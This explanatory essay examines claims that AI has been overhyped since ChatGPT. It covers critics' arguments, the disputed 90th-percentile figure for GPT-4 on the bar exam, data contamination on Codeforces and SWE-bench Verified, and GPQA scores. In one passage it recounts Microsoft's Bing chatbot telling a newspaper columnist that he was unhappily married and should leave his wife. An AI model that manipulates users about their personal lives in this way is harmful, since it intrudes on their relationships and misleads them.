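# Claims that AI is overhyped since ChatGPT, and how to tell demonstrated capability from marketing

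## What was promised after ChatGPT's release, and what the critics replied

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that replies to typed messages in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. By February 2023 it had gained 100 million users. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of the excitement around chatbots, describes this as the fastest growth of any application up to then. Leaders of companies that build or sell AI models greeted ChatGPT as the start of a new technological era. A looser group of researchers and writers replied that the excitement went beyond the evidence, and they called the excess "hype". The argument has continued through every generation of models since.

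Much of the debate over AI hype concerns capability claims, which are statements that an AI system can do a certain kind of task, under conditions that the speaker may or may not give. "ChatGPT can find the mistake in this piece of code" is one. "Language models can reason" is another, but it is harder to check. Hype means public claims or excitement that go beyond the evidence available at the time, so a promise can be hype when it is made and still come true later.

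### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could follow, picks one and adds it to the end. It repeats this several hundred times to produce an answer of a few paragraphs. The first version didn't look anything up, so everything it produced came from patterns in its training text and the words the user had just typed.

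A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI (2022) described how it trained ChatGPT to answer them. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company adjusted a model from its GPT-3.5 series to imitate those conversations. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and used those scores to adjust the chatbot further. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, moves a chatbot towards replies that people like, which can include false ones.

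OpenAI acknowledged in its launch announcement that the training had "no source of truth" and that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense. ChatGPT might say it didn't know the answer to a question, then answer a reworded version correctly. Its answers were also often too long, partly because the trainers had preferred longer ones. A comparison in the same announcement gives an idea of what people found new. When a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, OpenAI's earlier model wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT first pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then imagined the visit.

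Fluent programs misled people long before ChatGPT. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned a user's statements back into questions, like a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed to find that people confided in it. Psychologists call this tendency the ELIZA effect. In *The AI Con*, a critical book from 2025, Bender and Hanna explain that we know each other through words, so it is hard to read a sentence without imagining somebody behind it. This accounts for people trusting a chatbot too much, but it doesn't settle how much the chatbot can do, since people also trusted ELIZA, which could not have found a bug in code.

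### The promises

As early as 3 December 2022, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that "ChatGPT is scary good" and that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off. In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that the benefits of AI could be "so unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine". The following month he set out the company's aims in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". He wrote that such systems could speed up the world economy and help with almost any mental task. He also wrote that progress "could hit a wall", but this reservation was repeated less widely than the rest.

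In mid-March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. On 21 March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told an audience of programmers, "We are at the iPhone moment of AI". BigDATAwire's *Bill Gates Says the Age of AI Has Begun* (2023) paired his remark with one that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, made the same day. Gates considered AI "every bit as important as the PC, as the internet" (Prakash, 2023, *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’*). He expected it to help health workers and schools in poor countries, but only after years of testing and with help from governments and charities. He also acknowledged that the models still made things up.

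That same week, Sébastien Bubeck and other researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had early access to GPT-4 and had given it tasks in mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields. They concluded that one could reasonably regard it as an early, incomplete version of an artificial general intelligence system. They acknowledged that their method, which relied heavily on posing new problems and judging the answers, was informal and partly subjective.

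Some of these statements were easier to check in the spring of 2023 than others. Musk gave no date and no measure. Gates was making a judgement about historical importance, which takes decades to confirm. Bubeck and colleagues had a system and a set of tasks, so others could judge whether the tasks justified the paper's title. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), the physicist and data scientist Savannah Thais lists the paper among overstated claims of reasoning ability. She points out that language models did very well on MMLU, a popular test of knowledge and reasoning, but much worse than people on ConceptARC and PlanBench, which test abstraction and planning.

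### The critics

The early critics were a mixed company, and some of them liked the product.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected in January 2023 to the idea that ChatGPT was a scientific advance. He said it was well engineered but built largely on established techniques. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, remarked that the headlines read like sour grapes, a natural suspicion since Meta's own chatbot, BlenderBot, had flopped after its release the previous August. LeCun may have been right about the techniques, but that has little bearing on what the system could do, because an old method can give a new result when applied well. He also wrote, in a tweet of 22 January reproduced by Digital Trends, that language models were still inventing things. He thought this was fine in a writing assistant but bad in anything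 people would use to look up answers, and that human feedback reduced the most common mistakes without removing their cause.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor had made a similar case within a week of the release, in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*. They used "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth. In The Markup's *Decoding the Hype About AI*, Narayanan explained that training had made ChatGPT good at producing plausible text, and that its true statements were a side effect. He mentioned the technology site CNET, which had published as many as 75 AI-written articles, some with errors that a human writer would probably not have made. Yet he and Kapoor saw plenty of uses for ChatGPT, and they saw no fundamental barrier to further improvement in fiction writing.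 Narayanan doubted that language models were on the scale of the internet, though Gates had put AI level with it.

The argument from training has a limit, which Narayanan's wording allows for. A system trained for plausibility may still be right 60 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, and we have to measure its accuracy to find out which, because we can't infer it from the training objective alone.

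Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic, had argued in a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that making these models larger would not fix their factual and reasoning errors. He wanted to combine them with older methods that use explicit symbols and rules. After ChatGPT's release, he warned that such unreliable systems could also produce misinformation cheaply and in bulk.

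In the *New Yorker* in February 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared a language model to a blurry photograph of the web. He wrote that it stores the gist in compressed form and fills the gaps with guesses that look as sharp as everything else. His best evidence was that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, did much worse at adding long numbers than short ones, while a program that had grasped the rules of addition would do equally well on both. This is a better argument than the photograph because it can be tested: a model that added long numbers as well as short ones would count against him.

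The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, describe ChatGPT as a "synthetic media machine". They argue that its text carries no thought or intention to communicate, even when it is accurate, and that readers supply the meaning. They regard "AI" as a marketing term, which sellers attach to unrelated kinds of automation so that the reputation of one benefits the others. They accept some uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide where to look.

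Noam Chomsky based his criticism on the theory of language. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 *New York Times* essay, he and his co-authors, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, contrasted the program with a child, who learns a grammar from very little speech. They argued that a mind looks for explanations and can tell what is possible from what is not, whereas a program that matches patterns can learn an impossible language as easily as a possible one. This argument concerns what understanding is, so much of it would be unaffected even by a perfect score on every exam, and it is a poor guide to which tasks the next model will be able to do.

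### Five things that "overhyped" can mean

People who agree that AI is overhyped may agree on little else. "Overhyped" can mean at least five different things: that the systems lack the ability in question, that they have it but are unreliable, that they will stop improving, that they will not earn back their cost, or that the excitement serves the people selling them.

A flat claim that AI cannot do something is the easiest kind to disprove. One success at a new task is enough, provided that nobody helped behind the scenes and the answer was not in the training text. Proving inability is much harder, because a single failure may reflect the wording of the question. OpenAI admitted at launch that ChatGPT could fail a question and then answer a reworded version.

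To measure how unreliable a system is, a tester gives it the same task many times, in different wordings and under conditions close to real use, and counts how often it fails. A system that succeeds eight times in ten clearly has the ability, but a pharmacist might find it useless even if a novelist loved it. LeCun made this point about writing assistants and search engines.

Showing that progress will stop takes comparable results over several years and a forecaster willing to name a date, so a test of today's model isn't enough. Narayanan said in an interview for Matsakis (2023), *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*, that scaling, the practice of training ever larger models on more data, had "already basically stopped yielding dividends". Models kept improving after September 2023, partly through methods other than increasing their size. Both sides can badly misjudge the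 pace of progress, as they did with self-driving cars. Musk called the problem almost solved in 2015, and Huang thought in 2017 that the industry could realise the vision "right now". By 2022, as Thais notes, some observers had concluded that the effort was getting nowhere. Waymo, Google's sister company, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

Whether AI repays its cost depends on revenue, running expenses, the price and useful life of the chips, and what customers gain. The sums were large from the start. Microsoft announced in January 2023 that it meant to put $10 billion into OpenAI, and by the second quarter of 2024 AI and machine learning companies were receiving $27.1 billion from venture capital, nearly half of all such investment in the quarter. Bender and Hanna, who give these figures, add that many of the companies had no clear route to a profit.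 They may be right, but that would not show whether the products work. Britain's railways ran even though many investors in the railway boom of the 1840s lost their money.

AI products can also make money without working. Narayanan reserves the term "snake oil" for AI that does not work at all, and he finds most of it in software that claims to predict what people will do. His example is hiring tools that judge applicants by their facial expressions or by whether they keep a tidy desk. Companies sell these tools, but he says no study supports them.

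The remaining question is motive: who paid for a claim, who gained from it, and what the people making it knew at the time. Sometimes the evidence is damning. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, and used the inflated result in its marketing. Usually the evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI profits when people believe that ChatGPT can explain computer code, but that claim is true. An interest in a claim is a good reason to check it before accepting or rejecting it. Critics have interests too: LeCun worked for a competitor, and Narayanan and Kapoor had a forthcoming book on AI snake oil. Some critics also see self-interest in warnings that AI is dangerous, since such warnings can advertise its power.

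### How promises work before results exist

Sociologists who study technological promises, in a field called the sociology of expectations, focus more on the effects of a promise than on whether it is true. A promise attracts investors, staff and journalists, and pushes rival firms and governments to act before anyone has results. By the time results arrive, a good deal of money and reputation depends on them.

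These incentives also affect researchers. Thais reports that private investment in AI in 2022 was 18 times its 2013 level. The money came with an expectation of quick returns, and this combination produces what the policy scholar Steve Rayner named the "novelty trap", in which researchers gain by exaggerating how fast and original their work is and by saying less about safety and reliability. The incentives predate ChatGPT. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract funding for a summer workshop.

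Scholars disagree about how to define hype. Thais defines it as any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks support from sound experiments or theory, so a reader can check for it one sentence at a time. Bareis describes a social process in which promoters stage an exaggerated and implausible promise of future value and an audience passes it on with feeling. He applies Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to the promoters, as Narayanan had to the chatbot. The promoters are not exactly lying, because they are not attending to whether their claims are true. Bareis gives little credit to the best-known picture of this process, the "hype cycle" curve sold by the consultancy Gartner, which critics have called a folk theory with no empirical basis.

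To reconstruct the ChatGPT case, Bareis read the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures, mostly from the technology industry, and 86 *New York Times* articles, covering November 2022 to August 2024. He found a story with four parts.

- "Strategic ignorance" is the presentation of a text predictor as a source of knowledge. OpenAI's page invited users to "Ask me anything!", and Meta's chatbot later greeted them in much the same way.
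- "The weird and eerie" covers the alarm over chatbots that seemed to have a dark side. The best-known case is the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife.
- "The battle" is the story of a race between technology giants. The newspaper pressed it harder than the companies did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that talk of a race worried him.
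- "Crossing the line of the normal" joins promises of salvation to warnings of apocalypse. Bareis places here the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause the training of the strongest models for six months. No company paused.

This is a convincing description of how the story spread, but a weaker explanation of the boom. It rests on one researcher's interpretation of articles selected by hand from one newspaper, and Bareis acknowledges that he did not examine investment or share prices, where an effect of the story would show. The first building block also needs qualifying, because OpenAI invited users to ask anything but published a list of ChatGPT's faults on the day of release. Bareis also writes that the output of language models is always fictional, which is a claim about capability that a study of newspaper articles cannot test.

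He advises ignoring the promoters or challenging their standing to speak, because even hostile attention feeds the hype. That may be sound media strategy, but it doesn't help a hospital manager or a legislator who has to decide whether a particular product does what the seller says.

### Three questions

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a short guide from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) by Olawale Salaudeen and three colleagues, proposes asking what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. The guide is about claims that companies make for their models, but the same questions apply to a critic's claim that a model cannot do something.

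Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from constructs, which are abstract qualities, such as intelligence, that can only be inferred. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model will work as a calculator but little evidence that it is intelligent. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score.

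The vocabulary of AI makes it harder to tell what is being claimed. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) observe that many AI terms have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one. In some technical papers, "reasoning" means that a model writes out intermediate text before its final answer, but the public takes it to mean that the machine thinks. A company can benefit from the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when someone objects, even if no one intended to deceive.

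In March 2023, Bill Gates said that he had tested OpenAI the year before by challenging it to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take for university credit, without training it for the questions on the test. He expected this to take two or three years, but it took a few months. GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance* reports that the model scored 59 out of 60 on the multiple-choice section and received excellent marks on the open-ended questions.

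The test was one biology exam at the level of a good school-leaver. The score supports the smallest claim well, that the model could answer biology exam questions. Gates had a larger claim in mind, because he had chosen biology believing that passing would take critical thinking, which has to be inferred from the score. A high mark is decent evidence of critical thinking in a pupil who has read a few textbooks, but a program whose training text may have included a great many textbooks could get the same mark through recall. Problems unlike those in any textbook would be better evidence. IAPP's *Gates calls AI advancements revolutionary* (2023) quotes his largest claim, that AI is "as fundamental as the creation of the microprocessor". Gates may well be right about that, but a biology exam is not enough to show it.

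## GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known exam result of March 2023 was GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test that law graduates must pass to practise in most American states. When OpenAI launched the model on 14 March, it announced that GPT-4 had passed "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile, meaning that roughly 90 per cent of the people in the comparison scored lower. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

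The claim grew as others repeated it. Karen Sloan of Reuters reported that AI could now beat most law school graduates on the exam. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from the university where one of the study's authors teaches, presented the result as proof that a program could perform complex legal tasks at least as well as people. GPT-4 did pass, but passing doesn't show that it outscored nine people in ten or that it could do a lawyer's work.

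### How the study worked

Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, ran the exam with two employees of Casetext, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. OpenAI did not run it, but Casetext had something to gain from a good result because, as LawNext (2023) reported, the company had just launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4.

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share, takes 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from six essays and two "performance tests", in which candidates draft a document such as a memo from a supplied file of facts and law. Pass marks range from 260 to 273, and 270 is enough in the vast majority of states that use the exam.

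For the multiple-choice half, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) used a commercially available practice test of official past questions. GPT-4 answered 75.7 per cent correctly on average, against 68 per cent for the average student and 49.2 per cent for ChatGPT. It did best in contracts and worst in civil procedure, which is also the hardest subject for people.

The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. The researchers gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time because it wrote fuller answers that way. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, then compared each answer with sample answers published by state bars and agreed on a mark. Colleagues gave a selection of the answers marks at least as high. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both kinds of written task, where 4 is generally a pass. It also made mistakes, including one about how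 to divide the assets of an invalid trust. GPT-4's total score was 297, one point lower than OpenAI had announced and 27 points higher than most states require.

### One score, several percentiles

Converting a score of 297 or 298 into a percentile is hard because the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for the source of OpenAI's figure and reported in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that OpenAI had explained how it ranked GPT-4 on several other exams but cited nothing for this one. The only lead was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". The chart that fits is from Illinois in February 2019, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

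February is a poor month to choose because most people who sit the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35 per cent of them passed, compared with 62 per cent of first-timers. On the charts Martínez used, the median candidate scored the equivalent of about 264 points in February and 282 in July. Illinois requires 266 to pass, so the median February candidate failed.

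Against the July candidates in the same state, GPT-4's score falls from the 90th percentile to about the 68th. Even the July group includes repeaters, who make up roughly 23 per cent of candidates nationally, so Martínez next estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking the exam for the first time. Nobody publishes the spread of their scores, and he had to reconstruct it. First-timers average 143.8 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled this to get an average total of 287.6. He then assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width, the standard deviation σ, from the pass rate in New York:

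σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average score, and z is the point on a standard bell curve with the same share of people below it as failed the exam. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore roughly 0.3 standard deviations above average, ahead of 62 per cent of first-timers.

A comparison with lawyers should also leave out the people who failed. About 31 in every 100 first-time test takers fail, scoring below 270. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including all 31 who failed, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed, which puts it at the 45th percentile of that group. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which his table lists for a score of 300.

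| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

Every row of the table uses the same GPT-4 answers. OpenAI wrote of "test takers", and the July figure is the fairest interpretation of that phrase. The bottom row compares GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, but its essay figure is the roughest estimate in the table. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. He acknowledges that this is implausible, since a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers, but he expects the errors to balance out across the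 two halves.

GPT-4's own score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each one, and 79.5 per cent when he added worked examples and clearer instructions. Among July candidates, those scores rank at the 70th and 95th percentiles on this half of the exam. Katz and colleagues had used prompts that fell between these two, so they may have understated GPT-4's ability on multiple choice.

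### The dispute over the essays

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got almost exactly the same result as the original study, 75.6 per cent. He did not have the essays marked again, but an online version of his paper, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, describes several faults in the original marking. Katz and colleagues used sample answers whose scores the state bars had not disclosed, instead of the detailed list of points that official graders follow. Official graders also train and practise on 30 essays until their marks agree, without knowing who wrote them. The study's two markers reported no such training and knew they were marking a model's work.

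If GPT-4's true score on the written half were just nine points lower, it would drop from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates on that half. It would still have passed the exam unless the markers had scored it almost 30 points too high, and Martínez accepts that it passed. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process, and they posted GPT-4's answers online so that others could judge them.

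GPT-4's results on other writing exams are another reason for caution about its bar exam essay marks. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles in Advanced Placement English Literature and at about the 54th on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for postgraduate admissions. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on either. This is only weak evidence that the bar exam marks were too generous, because bar exam essays probably reward legal knowledge more than those exams do.

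Katz and Bommarito rejected the re-evaluation in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the 90th percentile conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with pre-pandemic candidates, who may have learned more. Discarding high scores might make the total of 297 too low, but it doesn't affect whether February candidates are the right comparison. The pandemic doesn't explain the gap either, since Martínez's July chart dates from 2018.

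GPT-4 passed the bar exam, its multiple-choice score has held up in repeat tests, and both sides agree that no official percentile exists. The 90th percentile is correct only for a group of test-takers made up mostly of people who had failed before, and OpenAI should have said so. The essay score remains uncertain, and trained bar graders would have to mark the answers blind to settle it. The improvement over GPT-3.5 was large by anyone's figures. Martínez estimates a rise from the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers to the 62nd, which is smaller than the rise OpenAI reported but still impressive.

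### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

A good score means less if the test questions or answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI checked for it by taking three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searching the training data for them. It found no matches for the bar exam. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that this search would miss a question if someone had changed the names and numbers in it.

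The written questions on the bar exam dated from July 2022, and most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, which was better protection against contamination than that search. GPT-4 did much better on the multiple-choice questions, which were older. It may have seen some of them in training, or it may find choosing an answer easier than writing one. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

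When a test keeps adding new questions, comparing a model's results on older and newer ones can help show whether it memorized the answers. Soon after GPT-4's release, Horace He tried it on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website that has published problems since 2010. GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then narrowed down the dates and found that it regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could also link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

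These were small, informal tests, but GPT-4's performance collapsed in the month its training data ended, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized earlier problems. The tests do not discredit OpenAI's Codeforces result, because the company used recent problems. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile on those, and the same table reported that it ranked at the 90th percentile on the bar exam.

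Roberts, Thakur and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to write programs for 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If GPT-4 was partly relying on memorized solutions, it should do better on problems that appeared there more often, but only when those appearances were early enough to be in its training data.

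The researchers measured the share of each problem's test cases that GPT-4's program passed, adjusting for the problem's difficulty. They reported the effect of copying as an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and a ratio of 1 means that copying makes no difference. Before the cutoff the ratio was 1.045, so each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count went with 4.5 per cent higher odds of passing. If GPT-4 would otherwise pass half of a problem's test cases, those higher odds mean it would pass about 51 per cent. The effect is small, but with so many problems it is very unlikely to be due to chance. After the cutoff the ratio was 1.000, with a margin of error from 0.986 to 1.014.

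If the link existed only because people copy easier or more typical problems more often, it should also have appeared in problems published after the cutoff. Other explanations remain possible. Old and new problems may differ in unmeasured ways, and recent problems had had less time to spread. GPT-4's training also included a little material from after September 2021, so the cutoff is not exact. The researchers repeated the test on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, and found a stronger link before the cutoff. But GPT-4 solved none of the later puzzles, so its success on them could not vary with the GitHub count.

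Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4 still passed some tests on problems from after the cutoff, and that it did better on the easier ones, as people do. Their results therefore do not show that it only recalls answers. Their method needs a test that has added questions over many years, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 had seen the bar exam's multiple-choice questions.

### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination was still distorting scores three years later on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a report of a problem and the project's code, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after programmers had screened the tasks, and AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they launched new models.

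On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop doing so. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it used GPT-5 to prompt its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task and the official solution, and had 15 turns to elicit details from the other model. OpenAI used a separate model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer in the strongest cases, and OpenAI staff reviewed the examples it published.

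All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. Claude recalled a programmer's comment in the code verbatim. This is much more direct evidence than the pattern on Codeforces, because the models produced the remembered text. But OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were affected, so nobody can subtract the effect of memory from the published scores.

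Faults in the benchmark also made models look worse than they were. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Those roughly 82 tasks made up 16 per cent of the benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. If no model could solve the flawed tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be around 84 per cent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail from a later version of the software.

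OpenAI had a possible motive for retiring the benchmark, because a contaminated test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, as the technology news site The Decoder observed. But OpenAI's own model was among those found to be contaminated, and Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

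### From the exam to the job

Even a perfect score on a new, fairly marked bar exam would not show that a model can do a lawyer's job. The Uniform Bar Exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike a lawyer's daily work. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, as Martínez points out, so a high percentile is a poorer measure of legal talent than it would be on an exam where every point counts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the bar exam overemphasizes subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. As with Gates's biology exam, a pass is weaker evidence of wider skills in a model than in a person.

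Katz and colleagues were more careful on this point than Illinois Tech was in its press release. They warned that GPT-4 could invent sources and misread facts, and advised that people check its work for the foreseeable future.

Models have improved much since then, and later tests more closely resemble legal work. On LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, the top model scored 88.56 per cent in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Because the tasks are public, that score has the same risk of contamination as scores on SWE-bench Verified.

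A 2026 Stanford study is more persuasive. The researchers, led by the law professor Julian Nyarko, had 16 law professors write answers to 40 questions about contract law. The professors then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. They preferred the model's answer in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). People can prefer an answer because it is fluent rather than correct, but Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* adds that the professors also flagged the models' answers as misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues'. The blind marking fixes a weakness of the original bar exam study. The Stanford study is good evidence that models can explain contract law at least as well as the people who teach it, though answering set questions is only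 part of what a client pays for.

Models do worse when the answer depends on where the client lives. In November 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, and NextLadder Ventures published an evaluation of how well 23 models serve as a first source of help for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that the models were better at explaining the law than at directing people to local services, where they met only 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria. The Uniform Bar Exam does not test the ability to make local referrals, though a tenant facing eviction may need the address of a legal aid office more than an explanation of housing law.

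Law firms are adopting generative AI quickly. In an industry survey from November 2026, 28 per cent of American firms with at least 20 lawyers said they had fully introduced it across several practice areas, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share rose from 23 to 56 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). These figures show that many firms now trust the tools with part of their work, but not how well the tools perform, since firms can buy software because of hype. In *Understanding the Impact of AI on the Legal Profession*, Glinton (2026) argues that the useful question is how AI is already changing the way legal work is organised, rather than whether it will replace lawyers.

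## The GPQA science test and the claim of graduate-level reasoning

In 2023 David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a science test for language models. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-choice questions and tried to make them hard to solve with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives scores of 65 per cent for people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field, and 34 per cent for skilled people from other fields. The first group's score rises to 74 per cent after discounting errors that they identified in hindsight. The second group spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely. Random guessing would get 25 per cent. GPT-4 got 39 per cent when the test came out.

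AI companies soon used the scores to make a larger claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the Stanford guide to AI claims, shows how Anthropic presented its GPQA result in 2024 as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Stanford HAI uses GPQA as its main example of a respected test whose results people overstate.

### From 39 to 96 per cent

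Most published scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both specialists who checked it answered correctly and no more than one of three outsiders did. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* records 30.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 50.3 per cent for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 73.2 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 85.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, reached 95.5 per cent. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the leading scores have bunched near the top. Another independent tester, Artificial Analysis, lists a highest score of 96.3 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page.

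The companies' own GPQA scores are largely trustworthy. Epoch AI ran the test on one model from each of seven companies that had published a score, and found no statistically significant difference between its result and the company's for any of them. OpenAI reported 85.7 per cent for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5. Six of the seven companies reported a slightly higher score than Epoch AI found, but the average gap was about one point. The comparison would not detect a small exaggeration, though it would probably detect one of ten points.

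Artificial Analysis prints the specialists' 65 per cent beside the models' Diamond scores, but that figure comes from the full set of 448 questions. A question qualified for Diamond only if both specialists who checked it answered correctly, so they scored 100 per cent on this subset by design. The same rule lowered the outsiders' score. A fair comparison between models and specialists needs specialists who had no part in choosing the questions to answer the same 198 questions.

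The top scores may also be close to the highest a model could get by answering correctly. Other specialists reviewed the Diamond questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked answers with deliberate errors. They disagreed with the question writers often enough that the researchers marked seven questions, or 3.5 per cent of the test, as unreliable. If the official answers to all seven are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5 per cent.

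### From right answers to reasoning

One sample question on Vals AI's page describes two quantum states that last for a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. The task is to choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. A student can work this out from the uncertainty principle: such short-lived states have slightly uncertain energies, and the gap between them has to be larger than that uncertainty. The four options also let the student skip the calculation. If one gap is wide enough, any larger gap is too, so if only one answer can be correct, it must be the largest.

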